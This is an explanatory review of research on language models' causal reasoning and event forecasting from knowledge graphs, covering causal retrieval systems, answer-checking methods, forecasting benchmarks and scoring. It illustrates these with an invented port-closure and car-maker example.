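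Models are also good at generating plausible steps between two events. Allein and colleagues gave nine models 276 pairs of causes and effects from climate discussions on Reddit and X, and asked for all possible causal chains between them. Without a graph or documents to draw on, the models produced more than 16,000 chains. When the researchers tested each link separately, the models usually classified it as causal, but they also classified about half of the links as causal when the researchers reversed them.

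Some of those reversals are reasonable. Pollution harms trees, and the loss of trees can increase water pollution. But a model's confirmation of its own link is weak evidence when the model would often confirm the reverse link too.

Human judgement was not a reliable standard either. Ten students judged 36 of the chains, with four students for each chain. Majorities accepted the causal links in 27 chains, but the students' agreement was barely better than chance. Two of four students accepted a chain in which "rich countries" led to industrialisation and a stronger greenhouse effect, which led back to "rich countries" before the chain reached climate change.

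A model asked to connect the strike to the car maker's cut could write a similar chain without any report. To check the chain, an auditor should ask for the sentence or triple that states each causal link, and treat any link without one as the model's inference.

### Whether omission or invention is more common

The competition results suggest that models mostly leave causes out, while Zhao and Yan's results suggest that they mostly invent them. The two studies used different models, but their task formats probably explain much of the difference in results.

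The competition's scoring favours short answers. Suppose a system assigns probability 1 to one cause and probability p to a second. Choosing only the first scores 1 − p/2 points on average, because the answer is incomplete if the second cause is also correct. Choosing both scores p points on average. Adding the second cause therefore raises the average score only if p is greater than 2/3, so a system tuned for this competition should leave out a cause to which it assigns a probability of 60%.

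The count of 52 over-selections also understates how often models chose wrong causes. On a question with one correct cause, a model that gives an answer and gets it wrong must have chosen at least one wrong option. Based on the accuracies in the table, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash together made about 74 such errors on the 210 questions of this kind. This exceeds the 52 over-selections recorded for all 14 models, so the count evidently leaves out answers that replaced the right cause with a wrong one. The ratio of 1,389 to 52 therefore compares answers that were too short with answers that were too long, and doesn't show how often models omitted right causes relative to how often they chose wrong ones.

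Zhao and Yan's format makes invented causes more visible. The model judges one pair at a time, and most pairs are not causal, so a model that tends to say yes will assert many false causes. It can't omit part of a chain, because it is never asked for one. Allein and colleagues ask for all possible chains, which encourages the model even more to supply links that no source states.

Missing a real cause and asserting a false one are both common errors, and neither is more common in general. Reducing one can increase the other. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* reports that models that found more of the real causes often also asserted more false ones. An auditor should therefore measure both the share of causes stated in the sources that the system misses and the share of causes it asserts that no source states. The tests should use the format that users will see, because a system that correctly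 answers "Did the port closure cause the cut?" may still leave out the port when someone asks why the car maker cut output.

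## Building a causal explanation from a graph and testing its links

When someone asks why a car maker cut output, an ordinary search returns facts closely related to the question, such as who supplies the company. Causal retrieval looks for links that connect causes to effects. News graphs contain few of these links, so causal retrieval systems usually build their own graphs from text. A language model can therefore invent a cause both when it builds the graph and when it writes the explanation.

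### From a text to an explanation

The invented newspaper report traced the cut in output to a stopped line, a salt shortage, a port closure and a strike. A causal retrieval system could process it in five steps:

1. It extracts cause-effect links: (strike, caused, port closure), (port closure, caused, salt shortage), (salt shortage, caused, stopped line) and (stopped line, caused, output cut).
2. It finds the node that matches the question, which is the output cut.
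3. It follows the causal links backwards to the strike. For a question about effects, it would follow them forwards.
4. It discards links that don't help to explain the outcome. The strike may also have caused traffic jams, but they are not part of this chain.
5. A language model writes the explanation from the remaining links.

The table compares how four systems carry out these steps: *CausalRAG* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025), *CC-RAG* (Parekh, Jiang and Han, 2025), *CDF-RAG* (Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani, 2025) and *CausalRAG2* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

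| Step | CausalRAG | CC-RAG | CDF-RAG | CausalRAG2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract links | A model extracts relations of any kind | GPT-4o extracts causes, relations and effects | A small classifier finds cause-effect pairs and GPT-4 checks them | A model extracts relations of any kind, then judges which groups of nodes have a causal connection |
| Find starting nodes | The three nodes closest in meaning to the question | Nodes that match the question's keywords | Nodes that match a rewritten question | The three closest nodes and three closest groups |
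| Follow links | Three steps along any link | Forwards to effects or backwards to causes | Along directed causal links | Along any link, with priority for causal connections between groups |
| Discard spurious links | A model picks out the causal paths | A model picks the chain that best answers the question | The system compares the answer with the retrieved links and rewrites it if they differ too much | A model keeps the items that form a causal chain and lists others as spurious |
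| Write the answer | From a causal summary | From the chosen chain | From causal links and text passages | From the remaining items |

Only CC-RAG and CDF-RAG store links that show which event is the cause. CausalRAG retrieves ordinary relations and relies on a model to find causes among them. Its prompt asks for a report with a section on "Major Causal Pathways", which may encourage the model to supply pathways even when the relations contain none. Wang and colleagues give diapers and beer as an example of a causal connection that ordinary search would miss, but statisticians usually cite the pair as a mere correlation in shopping data.

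CausalRAG2 adds a "causal gate" between two groups of nodes if a model rates a causal connection between their summaries as plausible. Later searches can jump from one group to the other. A gate has no direction, so one between port disruptions and car production would not show which one affects the other. Wang and colleagues also use "causal" broadly, to include logical dependencies and sequences of events in the text. Gates are therefore useful for search but are weak evidence that one thing causes another.

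CDF-RAG has a stricter filter. GPT-4 can reject a cause-effect pair or reverse its direction, but it is prompted to rely on its internal knowledge. That may work for "high blood pressure causes stroke", but it would work badly for the port example, because GPT-4 can't determine from internal knowledge whether a particular cell maker ran out of salt.

CDF-RAG also scores each answer by the share of retrieved causal links it preserves. A short, correct answer that uses two of ten links scores only 0.2, while an answer that repeats all ten and invents an eleventh scores 1. A separate score, based on the share of the answer's claims that lack support, should detect the invented link.

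### What the evaluations measured

Wang and colleagues tested CausalRAG on questions that a language model had written about academic papers. They scored the answers with Ragas, which uses a language model as judge. CausalRAG scored 78.0 out of 100 for faithfulness to the documents, compared with 67.4 for HippoRAG2, a graph-based system that doesn't identify causes.

CausalRAG did less well in later comparisons. In the tests of CausalRAG2, LeanRAG, which groups facts by meaning, had a higher F1 than CausalRAG on all five standard question sets. In the CDF-RAG tests with GPT-4, CausalRAG came fifth of six.

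Parekh and colleagues used 18 questions about Bitcoin prices and 25 about Gaucher disease, a rare genetic disorder. GPT-4o extracted the links, wrote the answers and was one of four judges. The judges preferred CC-RAG to ordinary retrieval and to GPT-4o alone on 14 and 15 questions respectively. Three human reviewers, whose votes are better evidence, preferred it on 10 and 13. But people can prefer an explanation for its clarity even if its causes are wrong.

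One of the paper's successes is doubtful for that reason. The question was how susceptibility genes affect the timely treatment of a complication of diabetes. CC-RAG built a chain in which the genes trigger diabetes, diabetes "necessitates" diagnosis, and early diagnosis "is critical for" timely treatment. The last link is a requirement, and a patient can need an early diagnosis without getting one. When the model used links that human experts had annotated, its answer was that the evidence was insufficient, which seems better.

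CDF-RAG's reported gains are larger. With GPT-4, it answered 89% to 94% of questions correctly on four datasets, 7 to 16 percentage points more than the next best system. But Khatibi and colleagues built the causal graph from the same four datasets, so it may have contained some of the answers. GPT-4 also vetted that graph, answered the questions and verified the "gold-standard" graph used to score retrieval. A perfect retrieval score on one medical dataset may partly reflect GPT-4 making the same judgments about both graphs.

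The causal graph also contributed only a small part of the improvement. As the researchers added components one at a time, the share of answers that a language model flagged as hallucinated fell from 18% to 7%. Adding the graph accounted for 2 of those 11 percentage points, while rewriting the questions and the retrieved knowledge accounted for 8.

In the evaluation of CausalRAG2, gpt-5-nano built the graph and answered the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers. On questions about academic papers, CausalRAG2's F1 was 0.6 to 3.2 points higher than the best competing system's in each of five subjects. Its lead was much larger on HotpotQA, 64.8 to 48.7.

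The gates seem to help. On computer science questions, replacing them with the same number of random connections lowered F1 from 31.6 to 23.9, and connecting groups with similar meanings instead lowered it to 24.9. Two experts accepted 191 of 200 gates as valid. The gates don't specify a direction of cause and effect, so the experts could not have checked it.

### A test for each link

An auditor can test a causal link by asking six questions. The table applies them to the link from the port closure to the stopped line, using invented dates and stock levels.

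| What to check | Port example |
|---|---|
| Direction: could the effect have caused the supposed cause? | A stopped line at one customer would not close a port. |
| Time order: did the cause come first? | The port closed on 3 March and the line stopped on 20 March. |
| Source: does a source state the causal link? | The newspaper report does. The triple (port, ships, lithium salt) does not. |
| Conditions: what else had to be true? | The cell maker had 17 days of salt in stock and could not get more elsewhere. |
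| Rival causes: what else could explain the effect? | A fire or a fall in orders could have stopped the line. |
| Without the cause: what would have happened? | If the port had stayed open, salt would have arrived and the line would probably have kept running. |

A disruption passes along a "supplies" link only if the customer's stocks run out before deliveries resume and the customer has no substitute. If the cell maker had held 60 days of salt and the port had reopened after 30, the closure would not have stopped the line, even though every triple in the graph would be the same. The auditor must repeat the test for the next link, because the car maker may have had its own stock of cells. If nobody knows the stock levels, the auditor should write only that the closure could have caused the cut.

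The answer to the last question can be misleading when there is a backup cause. Suppose the car maker had already planned to cut output in late April because of weak demand, but ran out of cells first. Output would have fallen by the end of April even without the closure, yet the closure still caused the earlier cut. The auditor should therefore ask when the effect would have happened and how large it would have been, as well as whether it would have happened at all.

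### Counterfactual questions about each path

Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026) automate part of this test in *Causal-Audit*, without using an outside graph or documents. If asked whether a port closure makes a production cut more or less likely, a model would propose effects of the closure, then effects of those effects, and keep the ones most relevant to the cut. The system then discards any path that contradicts the premise, such as one in which the port stays open.

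For each remaining link, the model judges whether actively increasing the first factor would tend to change the second in the stated direction. Its instructions are to reject the link if unsure. The system multiplies the link scores to get a path score and drops paths that score below 0.6. A long path can therefore fail even when every link has a high score. For example, five links at 0.9 each give a path score of 0.59, compared with 0.66 for four. The system then weighs the paths that predict an increase against those that predict a decrease.

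The table gives the range of accuracy for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Direct answer | Causal-Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Medical (200) | 42.5–66.0% | 67.0–81.5% |
| Scientific processes (212) | 31.1–56.1% | 60.4–67.9% |
| Drawn from CauseNet (100) | 66.0–72.0% | 79.0–87.0% |

These figures probably overstate the benefit, because they are the best of several attempts and every question had only two possible answers. One model's direct answers on scientific processes were right 31.1% of the time, while always answering "less" would have scored 53.3%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model misread the format or the direction of the question.

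The medical answer key is also a poor test of causal reasoning. Lan and colleagues derived it from how often symptoms and diseases occur together in patient records, so a model can do well by using correlations. For example, one question is how the absence of fatigue and aches affects the probability of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. The absence of these symptoms is evidence about whether someone has the disease, but it doesn't prevent the disease.

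The system answered that question correctly, but one of the paths it used included the absurd claim that a higher probability of infection lowers the probability of Chagas disease. The audit kept this path, and the links it kept scored about 0.9 to 1.0. An auditor should therefore also check links against a source document or a different model.

Critiques can also point out rival causes. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested critiques of faults such as unexamined confounders, which are factors that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. GPT-5.2 corrected 77.6% of its errors after such a critique, compared with 24.5% after feedback on the answer alone. The test included only answers already known to be wrong, information a deployed system would not have. Critiques can also lead a model to abandon a right answer, and in a related test they did more harm than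 good for GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

### Checking several answers instead of counting votes

Developers often ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This works badly when a question has several right answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of a model's attempts are right but split equally among four answers, so each gets 15%. The other 40% all give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote, and further attempts make that result more certain.

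Causal questions often have several right answers. Asked why the car maker cut output, a model might name the stopped line, the salt shortage or the strike, and all three could be correct. A program could accept any answer linked to the cut by a chain of recorded causes. It would accept none of these three on the original invented graph, because the recorded causes there stop at the port closure.

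Vaidya and colleagues built CALVER, a checker of this kind for more formal questions. Many of these are about which factors an analyst must hold constant to measure the effect of one variable on another. For instance, if the strike had spread to the car maker's own factory, it would be a confounder, because it would reduce output even with the port open. Several sets of factors may be valid, and a program can use the causal graph to check whether a proposed set is valid.

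The model puts its graph, question, method, derivation, result and answer in six separate fields. CALVER checks each field and selects the attempt that passes the most checks, without using the answer key. With eight attempts per question, it selected a valid answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 31% for voting. A language model judge with 72 billion parameters did no better than voting, even though it received the same graph. Checking only the format gave 23.5%, so the causal checks produced the gain.

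More attempts helped CALVER more than they helped voting. With 32 attempts from one model, CALVER reached 57.9% and voting reached 32.5%. In 576 cases where at least one attempt was valid, CALVER corrected 197 of voting's errors but replaced 54 right answers with wrong ones.

CALVER's advantage over voting also depends on how accurate the graph is. In one set of tests, CALVER beat voting by 14.7 points with the correct graph, 13.7 with 10% of the links deleted, 11.5 with 10% reversed, and 6.6 with a fully corrupted graph.

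### Writing the causal graph down first

In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) had models write a causal graph before judging a claim. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent. Several causal graphs usually fit the same list, and a claim counts as true only if it holds in all of them.

The model first fills in a structured summary called a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph). It draws an arrow where the direction is the same in every graph that fits the data, and a plain line where the data don't determine the direction. It then checks the claim against this summary in a second turn. Knowledge graphs could also use plain lines for events that seem connected when nobody knows which caused which.

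Over three runs, this method raised Qwen3.5 27B's average F1 from 77.5 to 86.5. GPT-5.4 mini gained less, from 85.4 to 88.6. The structure seems to matter more than the extra turn, because writing the first-turn analysis as ordinary prose lowered Qwen's score in one run from 73.0 to 67.6. In one case, Qwen had to decide whether two variables had a common effect. It reasoned in prose for 47,000 characters, wrongly removed the link from one variable to that effect, and answered no. With the structured summary, it kept the link and answered correctly.

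When Sun and colleagues then hid the original question data and swapped in a graph that reversed the right answer, the model changed its answer in 90% of cases. The written graph therefore strongly influences the answer, so it is worth auditing, but a false link in it can also lead the model to a false answer. Giving the model correct graphs removed most of its remaining errors, mainly because it had often failed to produce a usable graph itself.

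Another option is to train models to construct a causal graph before answering, as Li, Shen and colleagues do with their fine-tuning method, CDCR-SFT. Lan and colleagues tested it on their questions about scientific processes. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.7% with this training and 56.1% when it answered directly without it. Mistral 7B improved from 31.1% to 44.8%, but always answering "less" would have scored 53.3%. These tests used small, old models and a single benchmark, so they don't rule out larger benefits elsewhere, but they give little reason to expect that the training alone will prevent false causal links.

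If a model has not written a graph, an auditor can use a program to extract one from its reasoning. Chang and Geng report that their extraction method found 82% of the links and that 91% of those it extracted were correct. If the omissions are independent, the method would find every link of a four-link chain about 45% of the time (0.82⁴). An auditor who sees a gap or a strange link in an extracted graph should therefore check the model's original wording before attributing the error to the model.

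### When the explanation fits a false graph

An explanation can agree with a graph and still be false. CALVER's mathematical guarantee holds only if the causal graph and the data are correct. In one test, models built their own graphs from realistic stories with distracting details. CALVER checked each attempt against the graph the model had written for it, and Vaidya and colleagues then marked the selected answers against the true graph. CALVER's selections were correct 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for voting, so about half were wrong even though they came from the attempts that best fitted their own graphs.

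Only 34% of those graphs exactly matched the true one. A mistake far from the question may not affect the answer, but a single missing confounder can reverse it. When the text stated the causal links plainly, extracting one graph and having a program solve the question directly worked better than checking individual attempts. In a separate test, it scored 92.8% on the simplest texts, compared with 83.7% for checking attempts. On the most indirect texts, the two did about equally well.

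Accurate predictions don't show that a causal link is right either. Chang and Geng prove that when a hidden factor causes two events, rewards based only on those events cannot rule out a direct link between them. Suppose national strikes always close both the port and the car maker's own factory. A model that believes port closures cause production cuts will predict every cut correctly, even though the strikes stop the factory directly.

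A storm that closes the port without a strike would help separate the two explanations. If the car maker then ran short of cells and cut output, the supply route could carry the disruption. Steady output through a long closure would count against the supply explanation, unless the companies had larger stocks than usual. An auditor could also compare cell makers that depended on the port with similar ones that bought salt elsewhere. If only the dependent ones stopped their lines, the salt shortage is a likely cause. If both groups stopped at the same time, a shared cause, such as a fall in orders, is more likely.

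## Making a forecast from a time-stamped graph

An explanation of a production cut can use everything that happened up to the cut, but a forecast made on 10 March can use only what happened up to that date. Most research on forecasting from time-stamped graphs studies a narrower task than the question about the car maker, and its scores are easy to misread.

### The standard task and its scores

A dated fact consists of a first entity, a relation, a second entity and a date. One example is (Angela Merkel, visit, India, 25 March 2015), in the style of ICEWS, a collection of political events widely used for these tests. To make a test question, researchers hide the second entity and give the system only facts from before the fact's date. The system then ranks the entities that could fill the gap.

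Such a question presupposes that the event will happen. In the port example, the question might be "Which company will the cell maker supply on 17 March?", but the car maker needs to know whether any cells will arrive at all. A system that ranks entities well may still not help answer "Will the car maker cut output before 30 April?"

Researchers usually report two scores. Hits@k is the share of questions for which the right entity is among the top k. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the right entity's rank. Suppose the right entities for four questions come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 20th. Hits@1 is 25%, Hits@3 is 50% and Hits@10 is 75%, while the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20)/4 = 0.45. If a question has several right answers, most studies remove the others before counting the rank, so that one right answer doesn't push another down the list. Both scores depend only on the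 order of the answers, so they don't show how sure the system should be of its first choice.

### How language models came to be used

A large graph doesn't fit into a model's input, so a system has to select past facts. Liao, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *GenTKG*, select them with rules learned from the graph. One such rule might be that if A talks to B by telephone, A will later consult B, as Merkel did with Barack Obama in the summer of 2014. A rule's confidence is the share of cases in which the second event did follow the first. The system works in three steps:

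1. A program samples facts and looks back in time for earlier facts about the same two entities, favouring recent ones. It turns the pairs it finds into rules.
2. For each question, it collects past facts with the same first entity and relation, then facts with the relations that the rules connect to it, starting with the most reliable rule. It stops at about 50 facts.
3. It lists these facts from oldest to newest, and a language model completes the unfinished last line.

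Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,024 examples in this format. The table compares the fine-tuned model's results with the best result from methods that use no language model.

| Dataset | GenTKG, Hits@1 | Best other, Hits@1 | GenTKG, Hits@10 | Best other, Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 36.9% | 33.2% | 53.5% | 62.6% |
| ICEWS18 | 24.3% | 22.3% | 42.1% | 52.5% |
| GDELT | 13.9% | 11.3% | 30.5% | 35.1% |
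| YAGO | 79.2% | 63.8% | 84.3% | 83.1% |

GenTKG's first choice was correct more often, but on three of the four datasets the correct entity was less likely to be in its top ten. Liao and colleagues attribute this to the limit on how many facts fit into the input.

A more important limit for the port example is that each rule connects two events between the same pair of entities. For a question about the car maker, the system would retrieve only the car maker's own past facts, not the strike or the port closure.

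Rules also go out of date. *Large Language Models-guided Dynamic Adaptation for Temporal Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with LLM-DA, a system in which ChatGPT writes the rules and revises them. LLM-DA tests each rule on more recent facts, and ChatGPT rewrites any rule whose confidence is below 1%, using rules found in those facts as a guide. A program then applies the rules and combines the results with those of a conventional graph model.

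The revision helped a little. On ICEWS14, the MRR was 0.471 with revision and 0.457 without it, and both versions used the same old and recent facts. The graph model alone scored 0.441. Since ChatGPT writes rules and a program applies them, ChatGPT cannot name an entity from outside the graph. But the rules can be very weak, because the program uses any rule with a confidence above 1%.

In *Back to the Future*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained models to explain their forecasts. The model reads a short account of dated events, predicts whether another event will happen, and explains its prediction. It can also answer "unsure". The researchers produced the training explanations by having ChatGPT write up paths from existing graph methods. When ChatGPT judged an explanation flawed, they told it to revise the text so that the reasoning led to the correct prediction. Because ChatGPT was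 given the correct answer, a model trained on these explanations may learn to justify a forecast without learning how to make one.

Training raised the F1 of Llama 2 7B's predictions from 39.1 to 83.1. The "unsure" questions are more informative because they concern entities that the account never mentions. The trained model still gave a definite answer to 44% of them, and a 13-billion-parameter version did so for 35%. The other figures imply that these definite answers were nearly always "no".

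These systems are all old and built on old models. Chang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compare GenTKG with a successor, TGL-LLM, in *Integrate Temporal Graph Learning into LLM-based Temporal Knowledge Graph Model*. TGL-LLM replaces the list of facts with numerical summaries of each entity's recent activity, which a graph model produces and Llama 2 learns to interpret. On three datasets, TGL-LLM chose the right entity out of ten 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 29% to 41% for GenTKG.

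Such a large gain needs checking. The paper describes the history as ending before the question's date, but its formula includes facts from that date. If the program included them too, the numerical summaries could contain information about the answer. The summaries are also harder to audit than triples, because nobody can look up a row of numbers in a source.

### Graph facts compared with news text

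A graph leaves out much of what a news report contains, so a forecaster might do better with the reports themselves. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Temporal Event Forecasting* (Chang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MidEast-TE-mini, a dataset of 12,542 events that GPT-4 extracted from 3,692 news documents about the Middle East. Each question had six entities as possible answers, so guessing would score about 17%.

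| Model and choice of history | Graph facts | News summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, history chosen by fixed rules | 32.9% | 32.3% | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5, history chosen by retrieval | 35.3% | 32.3% | 35.4% |
| Vicuna 7B, fine-tuned, fixed rules | 52.7% | 52.7% | 58.0% |

Adding news to the graph facts made almost no difference without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gained about five points from having both, which suggests that models need training to benefit from this. The best method without a language model scored 39.7%.

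The content the system retrieved mattered as much as its format. GPT-3.5 scored 27.5% with no history, 32.3% with news retrieved from the same unfolding story, and 24.3% with news retrieved from all stories. Accuracy also tended to fall as the gap between the evidence and the predicted event grew from one day to 14. The invented forecast question involves a longer gap, of seven weeks.

The source of the wrong options had an even larger effect. In the main test, they came from recent related events. When the researchers instead drew them at random from the whole graph, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 with retrieved graph facts rose from about 35% to 64%, overtaking the methods without a language model. Accuracy on multiple-choice forecasts therefore means little unless readers know where the wrong options came from.

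The answer key also contains errors. Human reviewers accepted 72.6% of a sample of 78 extracted events, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The test questions come from the same extraction, so perhaps a quarter of the answers in the key are unsound. In about one in six of the errors, GPT-4 had recorded a future event as having already happened. A forecaster using such a graph could treat a planned strike as a past one.

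### Why repeating the past scores well

The simplest forecaster predicts the entity that most recently or most often completed the same fact. This works well because many recorded events are routine. The same governments meet repeatedly, and the same suppliers keep delivering to the same customers.

Suppose the cell maker in the invented example has delivered to the car maker every week for a year. A program that always answers "the car maker" when asked who will receive the next delivery is right every time. If a delivery fails in March, the graph contains no delivery for that week, so researchers have no fact to turn into a question. The program keeps its perfect score because the test leaves out the only week that could have stopped production.

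Language models also rely heavily on repetition. In *The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting*, Zhang, Abbood and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what types of event would occur between two countries. The models predicted the most frequent past type 60% to 80% of the time. Llama 3 70B had an F1 of 44.1 given only a count of past event types, 47.1 with the best combination of evidence, and 41.8 when it could search for evidence over several turns. With only news headlines it scored 14.5, partly because it had to translate them into the benchmark's event codes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequency strongly influences the predictions but doesn't fully determine them.

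An experiment with GenTKG's retrieval method supports the same conclusion. GPT-3.5 answered 26% of questions correctly when numbers replaced the entities' names, and 21% when the prompt included the names. Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not recalling the events from training. We would also expect this result if the model were continuing a pattern in a list without using any knowledge of the countries. In the paper's sample prompt, the last fact before the question has the same date as the question and already names the right answer.

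LLM-DA favors candidates based on recent events. It scores a candidate by adding the rule's confidence to a term that shrinks with time, e^(−0.1d), where d is the time since the earlier event. If d is in days, a candidate from a rule that holds 1% of the time scores about 0.91 when the event was yesterday (0.01 + 0.90), while one from a rule that holds half the time scores only 0.55 when the event was 30 days ago (0.50 + 0.05).

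The forecasts can still be correct, and repetition is a sensible way to predict routine events. But a high score is poor evidence that a system understands causes. A dispute may lead to both the telephone calls and the consultations, just as a national strike could close both the port and the car maker's factory.

A developer should therefore run the repetition program on the same questions as the system, and report separate results for questions that repetition can't answer because their answer has never appeared before with that entity and relation. To test whether a forecast depends on a supposed cause, such as the port closure, the developer can remove that event from the graph and ask again. If the forecast doesn't change, the closure probably wasn't the reason for it, even if the system gave it as the reason.

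### Where invention enters a forecast

Suppose the invented graph also records that the car maker cut output in April in each of the past two years. Asked the question of 10 March, a system replies:

"The car maker will probably cut output. The cell maker halved its deliveries on 6 March and stopped a line on 20 March. The car maker's other supplier, Northern Cells, has no spare capacity. Port closures lead to cuts every April."

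Every reason it gives is faulty, and each fault needs its own safeguard.

Northern Cells is not in the graph. A program can compare every name in the answer with the graph's nodes and flag any that don't match. Limiting the model to a list of nodes prevents the error, but it also rules out real companies missing from the graph, so the list should include "none of these".

The halved deliveries are a made-up past event. The system should have to cite a record for each past event, so that a program can look up the record and its date. This check won't catch an event that someone entered in error, such as a planned cut in deliveries recorded as a completed one, so an auditor should read the source for the few events the forecast depends on most.

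The April cuts are real, but the system has presented a repeated pattern as a cause. Unless the graph contains a causal claim, the system should report only that the car maker cut output in April of both years, whether the port was closed each time, and how often the port closed without a cut. If the port was open in both years, the pattern is no evidence that closures cause cuts, and the company may instead shut down for maintenance every spring.

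The stopped line is evidence from after the forecast date. Such evidence can get into the input when someone tests the system in May by pretending that the date is 10 March. An instruction to ignore later facts still leaves them in the input, so the developer should remove them before retrieval begins. The same cut-off has to apply to the facts used to learn rules, numerical summaries and news reports. Filtering by the date of each event is not enough if someone has since corrected or added to the graph. Using a copy saved before the forecast date is safer.

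### Outcomes the model has not seen in training

Removing later facts from the input doesn't remove what the model learned in training. Liao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested language models on ICEWS14, which covers events from 2014. Those models were trained years later, so their training data may have included the outcomes. Chang, Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Llama 2, whose training data ends in July 2023, on events from November 2023 to April 2024. The test events should postdate the training data of every model in a system, including any that writes rules or summarises news.

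In *Beyond Known Facts*, Amalvy and Huang (2026) generated facts that no model could have seen by using TLogic, a rule-based forecasting program, to extend the public knowledge graph YAGO through 2026. For each new fact, they picked a relation and four possible first entities, had TLogic predict the second entity, and kept the valid prediction with the highest confidence. A filter removed impossible facts, such as a city becoming someone's doctoral adviser. This produced 4,209 facts, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote a short news-style text for each.

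The researchers used these texts to test how well models extract facts. Models scored slightly lower on them than on real facts from 2022. The facts don't need to be true for this test, because the right answer is whatever the text states.

A forecasting test needs true outcomes, so these facts can't serve as its answer key. When Amalvy and Huang tested TLogic on real facts, its top ten predictions included a right answer only 43% of the time. A system scored against TLogic's predictions would gain points for repeating the same patterns, even where events turned out differently. It is safer to test forecasts with real questions whose outcomes became known after every model involved was trained.

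### Questions the evidence can answer

An outcome the model hasn't seen can still make a poor test if nothing in the evidence points to it. In *PROPHET*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate questions that news reports can help answer from those they can't. They collected questions from two forecasting websites, found 100 relevant articles for each question, and gave every article a score called Causal Intervened Likelihood. The score is the probability of the actual outcome if the reported event is made to happen, minus its probability if the event is prevented. A question counts as inferable if enough of its articles score above a threshold.

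Suppose the chance of a production cut in the port example is 50% with the port closed and 20% with it open. If the car maker does cut production, the article about the closure scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Nobody can observe these probabilities, so a language model estimates them. To make the calculation manageable, Tao and colleagues assume that later events don't affect earlier ones. They also divide the news into ten-day periods, and assume that events in the same period don't affect each other and that direct effects reach at most three periods ahead. Under the last assumption, the calculation would not connect an event to a slow result, such as a shortage that begins when two months of stock run out, unless an article reported a step in between.

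The method classified 99 questions as inferable and 53 as less inferable. Tao and colleagues measured forecast error as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, multiplied by 100. With the better of two retrieval methods, GPT-4o's error fell from 25.4 to 20.0 on the inferable questions but rose from 23.1 to 24.3 on the others. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, so the classification doesn't merely reflect the biases of GPT-4o, which had estimated the probabilities used in the classification.

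But calculating the score requires knowing the outcome. If the car maker gets through the closure without a cut, the probability of the actual outcome is 50% with the port closed and 80% with it open, so the same article scores −0.3. The evidence available on 10 March is the same in both cases. Selecting questions this way favours those where the news pointed in the right direction and removes many surprises, so a system that just follows the news will look better than it should. A fair evaluation would report results for both the selected and the removed questions, because a forecaster can't know in advance which group a question will fall into.

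For a live question, a developer can instead list the facts the answer depends on and see which are missing. In the port example, the missing facts include both companies' stocks, so the system has little basis for a confident forecast either way.

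## Judging whether a forecast follows from its evidence

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of a production cut in the invented port example, and the car maker does cut output in April. The outcome alone can't show whether the forecast came from reasoning, memory or luck, so an auditor also has to examine the evidence and the reasoning.

### What outcomes can show

Probability forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that a car maker will cut output scores 0.09 if it does and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

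If an event's true chance is q, a forecast of p has an average Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. No forecaster can remove the second term, which comes from chance. When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, only 0.04 better than one who always says 50%. It takes about 80 such questions before that difference is as large as its 95% margin of error.

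Testing a model on more questions reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't distinguish reasoning from recall, because a model that has memorized every outcome also gets an excellent Brier score.

### How WorldReasoner works

WorldReasoner, Chi and colleagues' framework, has 345 questions with known outcomes. Of these, 248 come from news reports and 97 from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, the framework simulates an earlier date, normally halfway between the question's opening and its resolution, and its search tool returns only stored articles dated before then. The model submits an answer with a probability, the sources it used and, in some settings, a causal graph of the events behind its forecast.

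After each question resolves, one language model agent collects articles and writes an explanation of the outcome. A second agent turns the explanation into a reference graph and scores events from 0 to 1 for impact on the outcome and for confidence. The key events are the five with the highest product of the two scores.

### Three scores for one forecast

The forecast, articles and reference graph in this example are invented. On 10 March, the model gives a 70% chance that a car maker will cut output, cites four articles and draws a graph with three events. The car maker cuts output on 12 April.

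The outcome score is simple. The forecast counts as correct because it was above 50%, and its Brier score is 0.09.

Source precision is the share of the cited articles that are also in the reference collection. Suppose the model cites four articles, and the collection includes those on the strike, the closure and the supply contract, but not the one on the car maker's new head office. Source precision is then 75%. If the model had instead cited a different newspaper's report of the closure, the score would fall to 50%, because only the identical article counts.

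Key-event recall is the share of the five key events that appear in the model's graph. A match requires similar wording and dates no more than seven days apart.

| Key event | Impact × confidence | In the model's graph | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell maker stops a line, 20 March | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Absent | No |
| Port closes, 3 March | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Port closes, 3 March | Yes |
| Cell maker runs out of lithium salt, 20 March | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | Cell maker runs out of lithium salt, 31 March | No, 11 days apart |
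| Dockers go on strike, 3 March | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Dockers go on strike, 3 March | Yes |
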